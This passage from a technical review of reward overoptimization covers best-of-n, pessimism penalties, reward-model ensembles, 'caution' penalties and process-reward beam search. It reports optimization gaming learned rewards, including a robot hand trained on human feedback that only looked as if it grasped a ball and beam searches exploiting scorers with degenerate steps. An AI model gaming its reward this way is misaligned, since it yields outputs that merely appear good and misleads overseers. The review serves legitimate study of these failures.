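|---|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 | 1.2 billion |
| log M | 0.990 | 150 million |
| √M | 0.803 | 1.1 million |
| M | 0.571 | 0.6 million |

The results clearly rule out the last two formulas, but not log M. If the curves for √(log M) and log M coincide at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ between those points by at most 4% of the total improvement. For the smallest reward model the difference in fit was not statistically significant, and with noisy labels log M fitted slightly better (0.954 against 0.951). For the two larger models with clean labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better. Under either formula, improving the result of search by collecting more data soon requires a very large number of additional comparisons.

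The fits also held where the theory's assumptions failed. On four test prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the stand-in's scores were skewed towards low values rather than normally distributed. The curve also showed no sign of Gao and colleagues' 2,000-comparison threshold, although it began at 600 comparisons.

These experiments are weaker evidence for the recommended budget. The fits are to the height of the peak, not the n at which it occurs. Aouad and colleagues also located each peak using the stand-in's scores on the test prompts, which a developer without true judgments would not have. Because they increased M by adding prompts, the experiments don't show the effect of collecting more comparisons on the same prompts.

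### A plateau in theory, a decline in practice

In Aouad and colleagues' construction, a larger search budget can never lower the expected true reward. Their learned reward is the posterior mean, which stays correct on average even for answers selected for their high scores. An answer outside the comparisons scores μ. Once the search has found the best answer that the data can identify, the expected true reward stops rising and further samples are wasted.

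An ordinary reward model overrates some unfamiliar answers instead of scoring them μ, so further search can lower the true reward, as Gao and colleagues found. The ceiling is consistent with such a drop because it only caps the gain. Aouad and colleagues warn that a budget growing faster than log(aM) risks overoptimization, but the harm would come from errors that their construction leaves out.

### What a stand-in cannot show

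If g is the stand-in's score, the learned reward's error has two parts:

r̂ − r* = (r̂ − g) + (g − r*)

A stand-in experiment measures only the first part. In the riddle above, the stand-in scored the pothole answer higher than "A sponge", so the experiment recorded a wrong answer as an improvement.

Such errors can hide a turning point completely. In the earlier example, where one answer in a thousand is worthless but has a learned reward of 10, the true reward peaks near n = 130 and falls to 1.19 at n = 1,000. If the second reward model also scores those answers at 10, the measured reward averages 7.5 at n = 1,000 and shows no decline.

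The two models are likely to share some errors because the smaller one learns from the larger one's labels. They may also share errors inherited from a common underlying language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, and traced them to the underlying language models. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on the same data. Gao and colleagues built all their models on GPT-3, and Raychev and colleagues built all of theirs on Qwen3. Aouad and colleagues' stand-in for the true reward came from a different family than their learned rewards, which reduces this risk.

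A second reward model from a different developer can still share the first model's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or share a developer or architecture. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42 on a standard set of answer pairs, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models. Six leading models provided only as much evidence as 1.9 independent judges. Adding five smaller open models raised this to 3.8, so a varied group makes a better check than a group of only strong models.

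Raychev and colleagues' results show how much can depend on which model stands in for the true reward. Their stand-in gives verdicts without reasoning, and in seven of eight comparisons it rated writers trained with non-reasoning judges above those trained with reasoning judges. When a different model compared 80 pairs of the resulting stories, it chose the story from the non-reasoning judges' writers in only 42. In one of the runs that the stand-in rated highly, 94% of the stories began with the same line.

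A second reward model used as the true reward can also make search look worse than it is. It may reward features that people don't value, and the learned reward may fail to reproduce this. Part of a measured decline could then come from losing features that only the second model rewards.

Human labels can also be wrong. Gao and colleagues point out that annotators sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want, and give the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Stand-in experiments leave out this source of overoptimization because they treat the labels as correct by definition.

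## Experiments with methods that restrain best-of-n

Most tests of methods that restrain best-of-n use problems with checkable answers, especially GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions. On these problems, researchers can measure the true reward directly instead of relying on a second reward model. An answer's true reward is 1 if its final number is right and 0 otherwise.

Some of these methods limit how far selection can move from the base model. This weakens the preference for all high-scoring answers, whether or not the reward model has misjudged them. Other methods lower the scores of answers that the reward model has probably misjudged, then return the highest-scoring answer as usual. Identifying those answers takes evidence besides the original score, such as a second reward model's score. These methods don't otherwise limit selection, so a larger search can still find any error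 that the evidence doesn't reveal.

### InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues tested InferenceTimePessimism on GSM8K, on college mathematics and chemistry questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, and on 512 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. They used open base models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and four reward models with 1.4 to 8 billion. They generated about 20,000 answers per question, then drew random subsets to simulate searches with n up to 8,192.

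The table shows some of the GSM8K results. Each figure is the percentage change from the base model's accuracy, so a rise from 50% to 60% would count as +20.

| Reward model | Mistral 7B: best-of-8,192 | Mistral 7B: InferenceTimePessimism | Llama 3B: best-of-8,192 | Llama 3B: InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −12.1 | +4.2 | −4.4 | +5.2 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | +22.5 | +25.4 | +11.5 | +14.4 |
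| Llama-RM (3B) | +58.3 | +57.3 | +27.4 | +27.5 |
| ARMO-RM (8B) | +63.7 | +53.2 | +30.5 | +29.7 |

With OASST, the smallest reward model, searching through 8,192 answers did worse than not searching. InferenceTimePessimism turned the loss into a small gain. With ARMO-RM, the largest, InferenceTimePessimism reduced Mistral's improvement by about a sixth.

The pattern is similar across all 44 combinations of base model, task and reward model in the paper's tables. InferenceTimePessimism did better than best-of-8,192 in 20 of the 22 cases with the two smaller reward models, but in only 8 of the 22 with the two larger ones. Many of the differences are within the margin of error.

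The comparison favours InferenceTimePessimism because Huang and colleagues report its results at the best β they tried, while keeping n at 8,192. A very large β gives every answer nearly the same weight, which is almost the same as not searching, so choosing β after seeing the results can avoid most of any loss. When n was also tuned, the two methods had similar accuracy, as the theory predicts for answers that are either right or wrong.

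The remaining advantage of InferenceTimePessimism is at large n. With β fixed, its accuracy barely fell as n grew. This held for a range of β, although avoiding the decline completely usually required tuning. Small values of β also produced a slight dip, caused by a shortcut in the experiments. When the algorithm rejected every candidate, which happens most often when n is small compared with 1/β, Huang and colleagues returned the best-of-n answer instead of a random one.

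With some reward models, best-of-n needed no restraint. On one GSM8K question that Huang and colleagues examined closely, ARMO-RM scored a right answer above every wrong one, so a large enough search would always succeed. They also compared the two methods on 128 open-ended questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but the results were too noisy to show which was better.

### Best-of-Tails

Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails, which selects more gently when many answers score near the maximum, on the same three benchmarks with the same four reward models. Their base models were Gemma 2B, Llama 3B and Mistral 7B, and n ran from 1 to 1,024. In their plots of true reward against learned reward as n grew, true reward often rose and then fell under best-of-n, while it levelled off early under their version of InferenceTimePessimism. Best-of-Tails reached a higher peak than InferenceTimePessimism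 in many of the plots and avoided the large declines seen with best-of-n.

It beat all the alternatives on the MATH problems with Mistral and Gemma-RM, but it only matched best-of-n on MMLU with Llama and Llama-RM, and only matched InferenceTimePessimism on GSM8K with Gemma and Gemma-RM. Results were similar on 805 open-ended prompts, where another reward model was used in place of the true reward.

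The version of InferenceTimePessimism in these tests may be weaker than the original. Hsu and colleagues weight each answer by 1 + r/λ, where r is its score between 0 and 1, and use no cutoff. However small λ is, an answer that scores 1 is then at most twice as likely to be chosen as one that scores 0.5. In the original algorithm, a small β raises the cutoff until only the top-scoring answers can be chosen. This difference could partly explain the early levelling-off.

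Best-of-Tails sets its constant κ₀ to the median tail estimate over the prompts. By its formula, half of the prompts then get an α of at least 1.5, however good the reward model is. At α = 1.5 and λ = 0.01, a perfect score makes an answer only 3.8 times as likely to be chosen as a score of 0.5 does. The setting therefore adapts to differences between prompts, but not to a reward model that is unreliable on all of them.

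### Temper and tilt

A third method limits selection with weights that someone sets using true rewards. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, a study from Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories, aim for the distribution

q(y) ∝ p(y)ᵃ × exp(b·r̂(y))

The exponent a adjusts the base model's temperature, and values above 1 favour answers that are already likely under that model. The number b controls how strongly the learned reward affects the choice, and it can be negative.

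Suppose the base model gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time, and the reward model scores A at 1 and B at 0. With a = 1 and b = 1, the probability of A rises to 80%. With a = 2 and b = 0, it rises to 69%, even though the reward has no effect. With a = 1 and b = −1, it falls to 36%.

Nobody can calculate q exactly for long answers, so Wang and colleagues draw n answers from the base model and pick one with probability proportional to exp((a − 1)·log p(y) + b·r̂(y)). The coefficient of log p(y) is a − 1 rather than a because sampling from the base model already weights each answer by p(y).

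Their first test used ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with two to five options. The base model was LLaVA 1.5 7B, which reads images as well as text. It was right 63.4% of the time when sampled and 66.1% when it always gave its most likely option. The reward was synthetic, and the experimenters chose how accurately it identified the right option. They set a and b on 200 questions with known answers and tested those values on the other 4,041.

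The calibrated combination generally did at least as well as either the base model or the reward alone. When the reward's accuracy was 40% or less, about the level of guessing, a version restricted to b ≥ 0 made no use of the reward. A version that allowed negative b did better, because a reward that is wrong more often than chance helps rule options out.

The synthetic reward made errors at the same rate in calibration and in testing, and no question had more than five possible answers. The experiment therefore shows that 200 true judgments can be enough to estimate how much to trust a reward on average. It doesn't test whether the weights still work when a large search finds rare errors that didn't appear in the 200 questions.

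In a second test, on GSM8K, the scores came from four language models instead of a trained reward model. Each score was the average log-probability that a model gave to the words of an answer. One model generated up to 200 answers, and Wang and colleagues again used 200 questions to set the weights for combining the four scores. The combination tended to beat best-of-n with any one score or with their plain sum, and it improved more steadily as n grew. Gentle selection no longer helped once the score was this good, and returning the answer with the highest combined score worked even better than sampling answers in proportion to their weights.

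Much of the gain came from one strong model. When Gemma 3 1B generated the answers, its own score had a weight of −0.04 and Phi-3.5 Mini's had a weight of 33.9. A single answer from Phi is right 81.5% of the time, compared with 43.7% for Gemma, and selecting among Gemma's answers never matched Phi's accuracy. When Phi generated the answers, every method improved accuracy only slightly.

### Reward-model ensembles

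The oldest of the penalties uses several reward models. In 2023 Coste and colleagues combined the scores of their five reward models, which differed only in their random seeds, in three ways:

- **Mean:** the average of the five scores.
- **Minimum:** the lowest of the five.
- **Variance-penalized:** the average minus λ times the variance of the five scores.

The table applies these rules to three invented answers, with λ = 0.5. One reward model badly overrates answer A, and all five overrate answer C.

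| Answer | Five scores | True quality | Mean | Minimum | Variance-penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| B | 2.4, 2.5, 2.3, 2.4, 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| C | 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Between A and B, the mean selects the wrong one and the other two rules select the right one. If C is among the candidates, every rule selects it.

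Coste and colleagues found that, with clean training labels, all three rules raised the final score on a stand-in for true reward under best-of-n by up to about 30% over the average for a single reward model. With a quarter of the labels wrong, the gain reached about 75%. In that noisy case, the score still declined at large n under the mean, but not under the minimum or the variance penalty. Most values of λ worked well, and adding a fifth reward model to an ensemble of four helped little.

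They also tracked how much the members disagreed during reinforcement learning. When training maximized the mean score, the variance of the five scores nearly tripled with clean labels and rose about 2.5 times with noisy ones. With a variance penalty and noisy labels, it rose by only about 20%. Optimizing the mean evidently pushed the model towards answers that some members overrated, an error that a variance penalty can catch.

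### Why shared errors survive

The five reward models shared their training data and pretrained network, so they could have learned many of the same mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) studied this problem. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), that study found that ensembles were more useful when their members differed before reward training, but every member still missed some kinds of failure.

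Afrin and Shihab work out how much such overlap matters. Suppose J reward models each have an error with variance σ², and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ. The error of their mean then has variance

v = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Averaging J reward models with independent errors of variance σ² reduces the error variance to σ²/J. If the errors have a pairwise correlation ρ above zero, the variance cannot fall below ρσ² however many models are added, and the ensemble is equivalent to J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent models. In one test, four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones.

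Disagreement between the models measures something else. If the models have no constant biases for a given prompt, the expected variance of their scores is

σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

As the correlation ρ between the models' errors approaches 1, the variance across the models goes to zero, but the error of their mean does not shrink. A variance penalty therefore gives no protection against errors that the models share.

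An ensemble's scores can't be used to detect errors that all its models share, just as a single model's scores can't be used to detect its own errors. Afrin and Shihab prove this by adding any function to the true quality and subtracting it from every model's error, which leaves all the scores unchanged.

Their analysis also shows how much more search an ensemble allows. If the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v, the expected overstatement of the selected answer's reward is at most √(2v·log n), not counting any constant bias for the prompt. With σ = 1 for each model and n = 32, this bound is 2.63 for one reward model, 2.15 for four models equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and 1.32 for four independent models.

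The bound stays the same as long as v·log n does, so an ensemble worth m independent models can search nᵐ answers with the same bound as one model searching n. If one model searches 32 answers, four independent models could search about a million, while four correlated models worth 1.5 independent ones could search only about 180. Both figures depend on the assumption about tails, and a rare fault that gives a few bad answers very high scores would violate that assumption.

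Afrin and Shihab then compared six ways of combining scores on GSM8K, using five reward models and 32 answers per question from a very weak base model, SmolLM2 360M. Of the 120 test questions, 44 had at least one right answer among the 32. The mean selected a right answer for 12 of these questions, the minimum and the variance penalty for 13 each, and the best single reward model for 9. Even the best rules missed a right answer on most of the 44 questions, and none was clearly better than the mean. Averaging all five models beat the average single model by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and reduced the overstatement in the selected scores.

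Measuring the shared error is also difficult. If a held-out reward model stands in for true quality, its random errors can't be distinguished from errors that all the ensemble's members share. Afrin and Shihab show that using two stand-ins with independent errors would remove this effect, but a suitable pair may be hard to find. The two they compared had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. They also derived a guarantee that doesn't rely on the assumption about tails, but with 80 pairs of answers it was too loose to be informative. A useful version would have needed about 100,000 pairs.

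### Caution

A penalty can also come from inside a single reward model. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, check whether an answer looks familiar to the reward model, using the numbers that the network calculates on the way to its score. Their method works as follows:

1. Sample answers from the base model to a set of training questions. Nobody needs to label them.
2. Run the answers through the reward model and record its internal features, T(x, y), at one chosen layer.
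3. Train a second network P to predict these features from the question and the answer.
4. During the search, calculate the prediction error u(x, y) = ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖² for each candidate.
5. Return the answer with the highest value of r̂(x, y) − λu(x, y).

The second network learns to predict the features of typical answers. It tends to be wrong on unusual answers, so u is large for them. Yu and colleagues rescale both r̂ and u to have mean 0 and variance 1, which makes λ easier to interpret.

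Caution reverses curiosity, an older reinforcement learning technique that rewards an agent for reaching situations where its predictions fail, so that it explores them. Caution turns this bonus into a penalty because best-of-n, unlike an exploring agent, never tests the response it selects. Unlike conservative objective models, caution leaves the trained reward model unchanged.

Yu and colleagues used Llama 3.2 3B as the base model and OASST as the reward model, with n up to 512. They trained the second network only on answers to GSM8K's training questions. They tested the method on GSM8K's test questions, on MATH-500, which has harder mathematics, and on BigBench-Hard, which covers other kinds of reasoning. The table gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512, in percent.

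| Benchmark | Plain best-of-n | Caution (score and penalty) | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On GSM8K, caution was 9.6 points more accurate than plain best-of-n at n = 512. Its peak accuracy was also 3.3 points higher, so tuning n would not have let plain best-of-n match it. Yu and colleagues report gains of 4.2% and 15.5%, but these are relative, and the second compares caution's peak with plain best-of-n's final accuracy. They also say caution's accuracy rises steadily with n, although in their results it falls 1.5 points from its peak.

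Caution can be roughly compared with InferenceTimePessimism because Huang and colleagues also tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with OASST on GSM8K. InferenceTimePessimism was about 10% more accurate, in relative terms, than best-of-8,192, and caution was about 13% more accurate than best-of-512. The difference is clearer against tuned best-of-n, which caution beat and InferenceTimePessimism roughly matched. Block co-wrote both papers, and the later one criticizes the earlier method as too conservative in practice.

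### What the penalty detects

The choice of features matters a lot. To test this, Yu and colleagues replaced the reward model's features with those of a random, untrained network. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K at different penalty weights, where 0 uses only the score and 1 uses only the penalty.

| Weight on penalty | Reward model's features: peak | Reward model's features: n = 512 | Random features: peak | Random features: n = 512 |
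|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9 | 71.2 | 78.9 | 71.2 |
| 0.4 | 80.3 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 72.1 |
| 0.8 | 82.1 | 81.0 | 78.1 | 74.9 |
| 1 | 81.3 | 79.8 | 77.0 | 72.9 |

Random features reduced the decline slightly but also lowered the peak. With the reward model's features, weights of 0.6 and 0.8 both worked well.

The second network also shouldn't predict too accurately. Larger versions, with a prediction error of 0.127 on the paper's scale, reached 78.4% to 80.2% at n = 512, while smaller versions with about twice the error reached 81.3% to 82.2%. Yu and colleagues suggest that the larger networks could also predict the features of unusual answers, so prediction error no longer distinguished those answers from ordinary ones.

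Two examples show how the penalty changed the ranking of answers. One answer to a question about laundry explained its steps at length but misread the question and reached the wrong number. It also left out the marker that the instructions required before the final answer. The reward model ranked it first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. For a question about a pet shop, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the required format up from 976th to first.

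So the penalty may work partly by filtering out answers in the wrong format. That would also help explain why plain best-of-n's accuracy fell to 1.7% on BigBench-Hard. Many of the benchmark's questions are multiple-choice, so even guessing should score higher, unless the selected answers often failed to state a choice in the expected form.

### When the penalty beats the score

Compared with using the penalty alone, adding the reward model's score lowered accuracy at n = 512 by 1.8 points on MATH-500 and by 11.1 points on BigBench-Hard. On GSM8K, adding the score raised accuracy by only 0.8 points.

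In Huang and colleagues' tables, best-of-8,192 with the OASST reward model was less accurate than the base model in 9 of 11 combinations of base model and task. With Llama-RM and ARMO-RM, it was more accurate in all 22. Yu and colleagues chose OASST because it did better on GSM8K than two other small reward models, though with all three, accuracy rose and then fell as n grew. They attribute the transfer results to questions much harder than those the reward model had learned from, where it rewards the appearance of good reasoning. Their results show that caution helps with a weak reward model. With a strong one, there may be little decline to prevent, and the penalty could reject good answers.

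The results also suggest that u is more than an error estimate. An ordinary standard error would be a poor basis for choosing an answer by itself, because a bad answer can have a reliable score. Selecting by the penalty alone works because it favours typical answers, which are often right on these questions. Majority voting relies on a similar tendency. The penalty's success is therefore weak evidence that u measures the reward model's errors. A direct test would compare u with the size of those errors on answers of known quality.

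The distinction matters most where the best answers are unusual. If a base model solves a problem once in a thousand tries and usually makes the same mistake, a preference for typical answers will favour the mistake. That preference could also count against an original proof or an unusually good essay. Yu and colleagues prove that caution beats best-of-n by a margin that grows at least as fast as √(log n), but only in a simplified linear model with strong assumptions about the features. They expect the method to carry over to safety and alignment tasks, but they tested it only on reasoning questions.

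### Compute, tuning and the need for a true reward

All these methods generate n answers, as best-of-n does. They differ in how much work they add and how their settings are chosen.

| Method | Added work | Main settings | How the experiments set them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned best-of-n | None | n | Known answers |
| InferenceTimePessimism | Sorting the scores | β | Known answers |
| Best-of-Tails | Sorting the scores | λ, κ₀, K | κ₀ from the scores, K from n; λ separately |
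| Temper and tilt | A score from each model | a, b, or one weight per model | 200 questions with known answers |
| Ensemble, minimum | Four more reward models to train and run | Number of members | No true reward needed |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | Four more reward models to train and run | λ, number of members | Results from a stand-in |
| Caution | One extra network to train; roughly one more scoring pass per answer | λ, layer, size of network | Training without labels; λ compared on known answers |

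InferenceTimePessimism may accept an answer early, especially with a large β, but this saves little because calculating the cutoff already requires all n candidates. An ensemble adds the most scoring, although its members can be small. In the main experiments by Coste and colleagues, each member had 44 million parameters.

Only the minimum rule and the training step of caution clearly need no true reward. Hsu and colleagues can set κ₀ without one, but they acknowledge that the settings of Best-of-Tails still need validation. The best λ for caution depends on how reliable the reward model is. A developer who reused the λ that worked on GSM8K would have lost half of the available accuracy on BigBench-Hard at n = 512, and would have needed known answers to notice the loss.

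Someone with enough known answers to choose β or λ could use them to choose n instead, so the fair comparison for most of these methods is tuned best-of-n. Caution's 3.3-point advantage on GSM8K is the clearest case here of a restraint beating tuned best-of-n with a trained reward model. The limits on selection are more useful as protection against a badly chosen n, because the guarantee for a fixed β holds however many answers the search draws.

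A better reward model can make a much larger difference than any of these restraints. For Mistral on GSM8K, plain best-of-8,192 with OASST produced a 12% loss, which InferenceTimePessimism turned into a 4% gain. Plain best-of-8,192 with ARMO-RM produced a 64% gain. ARMO-RM has nearly six times as many parameters as OASST, so scoring an answer with it takes roughly as much compute as using an ensemble of five or six OASST-sized models.

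## Experiments with search that scores partial answers

Best-of-n completes every answer, even one that goes wrong in its first line, because the reward model scores only finished answers. A process reward model scores an answer after each step, so a search can drop a bad start early, which could greatly reduce computation. If a base model has a 50% chance of getting each of 20 steps right, it gets all 20 right about once in a million attempts. With a scorer that always recognized the right step, the search would need two tries per step on average, or about 40 sampled steps.

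Early process reward models were trained on human labels for each step of a solution. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, trained one on a public dataset of such labels and found that even best-of-n easily exploited it. They suspected a mismatch between the labelled solutions, which GPT-4 had written, and those of their base model, PaLM 2. They switched to a method that needs no human labels. The base model writes several endings from each step of a solution, and the share that reach the right answer becomes the training target for that step. A score of 0.6 means the base model is predicted to finish correctly 60% of the time from that point.

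### Beam search on a small tree

Beam search uses these scores to decide which partial solutions to continue:

1. Sample N first steps.
2. Score each partial solution.
3. Keep the N/M with the highest scores.
4. Sample M next steps for each one kept, which makes N partial solutions again, and return to step 2.

When the solutions are complete, the search selects an answer from them. The table uses invented numbers to show two rounds with N = 4 and M = 2. The true chance is how often the base model would reach the right answer from that point.

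| Round | Partial solution | True chance | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 60% | 0.55 | Keep |
| 1 | B | 50% | 0.50 | Drop |
| 1 | C | 0% | 0.70 | Keep |
| 1 | D | 10% | 0.20 | Drop |
| 2 | A, then A1 | 80% | 0.58 | Drop |
| 2 | A, then A2 | 40% | 0.35 | Drop |
| 2 | C, then C1 | 0% | 0.75 | Keep |
| 2 | C, then C2 | 0% | 0.60 | Keep |

The scorer badly overrates C, then overrates C1 and C2 because both contain C. After two rounds, every remaining path is wrong, and the search can't return to A. If the base model had completed an answer from each of the four first steps, at least one would have been right 82% of the time.

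Choosing at every step also compounds the selection, as repeated revision does. Keeping the best of four candidates at each of ten steps takes 40 sampled steps, the same as best-of-4 on complete answers, but it can make an answer about a million (4¹⁰) times more likely. The KL divergence adds up over the steps to 6.4 nats, the same as choosing the best of nearly 1,600 complete answers.

### Easy and hard problems

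Snell and colleagues compared beam search with best-of-n on 500 MATH problems, with budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256 generations. They sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the base model solved them in 2,048 attempts. Both methods added up the scores of all solutions that reached the same answer and chose the answer with the highest total, which gives some protection against a single overrated solution.

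On the two easiest levels, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew, while best-of-n did not. On levels 3 and 4, beam search was consistently better than best-of-n, and neither made much progress on level 5. Over all levels, beam search was well ahead at small budgets but often behind at large ones. Some of its solutions ended in repetitive, uninformative steps, and others were only one or two steps long, which suggests that the search was exploiting the scorer. Snell and colleagues reason that the scorer is mostly right on easy problems, so more search mainly amplifies its errors, while on harder problems the base model needs guidance to reach a right answer at all.

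They also tried scoring each step by generating up to three more steps and scoring the longer answer. This lookahead generally did worse than the other methods at the same budget. They attribute this partly to exploitation, but lookahead also uses computation that could have generated more candidates, so the result doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

Choosing the best method for each difficulty level nearly matched best-of-64 using 16 generations. The 16 generations don't include the 2,048 samples per problem used to estimate difficulty.

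*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found the same crossover as earlier work, but a different effect of problem difficulty. Beam search beat repeated sampling on GSM8K and MATH when there were few samples and lost when there were many. The loss was worse on harder problems and on problems unlike the training data. One reason for the difference may be that the paper measured whether any finished solution was right, rather than whether the search selected a right one. More independent samples can only improve this measure, but beam search can discard the only path to a right answer.

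### A predicted limit on width

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, apply the winner's curse to each step to predict how wide a beam can usefully be. Suppose a step has n candidates, of which one is right and the others are wrong. The right one is better by Δ, and every score has an independent normal error with standard deviation σ. The highest score among the wrong candidates then overstates their quality by about

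σ√(2 log(n − 1))

Once this exceeds Δ, the best-scoring wrong candidate outscores the right one on average. Setting the two equal gives the predicted maximum number of candidates:

n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ²/(2σ²))

In their version of beam search, each of k paths gets k continuations, so n = k² and the maximum width is √n̂, rounded down.

| Δ/σ | Maximum candidates | Maximum width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
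| 2.33 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 |
| 4 | 2,982 | 54 |

To test this, they ran beam search on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, with three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They scored partial answers with either a process reward model or perplexity, which measures how predictable the text is to the language model that generated it and needs no training. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly at each beam width.

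| Model | Scorer | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama | Perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Mistral | Perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen | Process reward | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama | Process reward | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral | Process reward | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

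Dalal and colleagues conclude that the maximum width is 1 for perplexity and at least 4 for the process reward model. But they didn't measure Δ or σ, so they inferred these limits from the results instead of predicting them. They tested no width above 4, where one subject with one random seed took about a week on a GPU. The experiment shows that scorer quality matters, but it didn't reach a width at which results with the process reward model began to decline. The declines with perplexity are also uncertain, because they are no more than about 1.5 standard errors.

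The formula also doesn't show where wider search starts to lower accuracy. With Δ/σ = 2.33 and 16 candidates, the supposed limit, the right candidate still has the highest score 70% of the time, compared with 6% for a random pick. Part of the discrepancy comes from the formula's approximation, which puts the average maximum of 15 standard normal errors at 2.33 instead of the true 1.74. More fundamentally, as with best-of-n, independent normal errors of equal size can't make selection harmful. If wider search does lower accuracy, the scorer must be making errors that this model omits, such as systematically overrating fluent but wrong steps.

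Dalal and colleagues suggest using the gap between the two highest scores as a warning sign, since it can be measured without knowing the correct answers. In one subject, 44% of the choices made with perplexity had a gap below 0.1. A small gap is ambiguous, though, because two equally good steps should also score about the same.

### Accumulation with depth

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, calculate how often a search must lose every sound path, meaning every partial solution that can still lead to the right answer. Suppose a step has S sound candidates and U unsound ones, and the search keeps only the top scorer. Let Γ be the largest lead that any sound candidate has over any unsound one before random error, and σ the standard deviation of that error. Then for any number a,

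P(the search keeps an unsound candidate) ≥ Φ(a)^S × [1 − Φ(a + Γ/σ)^U]

The proof sets a cutoff *a* standard deviations above the best sound candidate's error-free score. The first factor is a lower bound on the chance that every sound candidate stays below the cutoff, and the second is a lower bound on the chance that at least one unsound candidate exceeds it. The cutoff is only a device for the proof. The bound rises smoothly as Γ/σ falls, and there is no particular level of scorer error at which search suddenly fails.

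With one sound candidate, 15 unsound ones and Γ/σ = 2.33, the best choice of *a* gives a lower bound of 13% on the failure rate. The actual rate is 30%, as in the previous example. Keeping the top four candidates instead of one reduces it to about 6%, because the search now fails only when at least four unsound candidates outscore the sound one.

Small risks still add up, because a search that has dropped every sound path can't recover. If the same odds applied independently at each of ten steps, a sound path would survive 3% of the time when the search keeps one candidate and 52% when it keeps four. Real searches may do better, since a sound path often has several sound continuations. A language model can also notice and correct an earlier mistake, so some paths that look lost are recoverable.

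Joo and Klabjan assume that scores become more accurate later in a solution, so in their analysis depth hurts only because it adds chances to fail. They also cite experiments by Cinquin and colleagues (2025) in which tree search fell further behind best-of-n as the search went deeper.

### Keeping dissimilar paths

Joo and Klabjan's repair, maximin search, assumes that similar partial solutions have similar scoring errors. It keeps the set of m candidates that maximizes

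(sum of their scores) − B√(sum of K_ij over all pairs i, j in the set)

K_ij measures the similarity of two candidates' internal representations in the process reward model. It ranges from 0 to 1, and is 1 between a candidate and itself. If B is large enough to bound the errors, the formula gives a lower bound on the set's total true value.

In the small tree, suppose C1 and C2 have a similarity of 0.95, C1 and A1 have a similarity of 0.1, and B is 0.2. The pair C1 and C2 scores 1.35 − 0.2 × √3.9 = 0.96. The pair C1 and A1 scores 1.33 − 0.2 × √2.2 = 1.03, so the search keeps A1, which can lead to the right answer. If the search kept only one candidate, the penalty would be the same for every candidate and would not affect which one it kept.

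They tested the method with two small base models and a 1.5-billion-parameter process reward model. The table shows percent accuracy on MATH-500.

| Base model | Budget | Best-of-n | Beam search | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 16 | 75.2 | 72.4 | 76.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 64 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 16 | 63.4 | 63.2 | 63.8 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 64 | 65.8 | 66.4 | 70.2 |

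Across MATH-500, GSM8K and two AIME competitions, maximin was best or tied for best in 14 of 16 settings and added under 0.3% to the running time. The paper reports average gains of 17% to 35% over beam search, but its results table gives relative gains of 3% to 28%. Most of the gain comes from AIME, where each competition has only 30 problems and scores were very low. On GSM8K and MATH-500, results ranged from a 0.2% loss to a 6.1% gain.

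On 100 MATH problems, accuracy ranged from 71% to 78% depending on the fixed value of B, compared with 76% for ordinary beam search. A rule that sets B from how much the scores vary along each path, without using known answers, reached 79%. Joo and Klabjan describe the rule as a way to scale the penalty, not as a consistent estimate of the scorer's error.

### Backtracking

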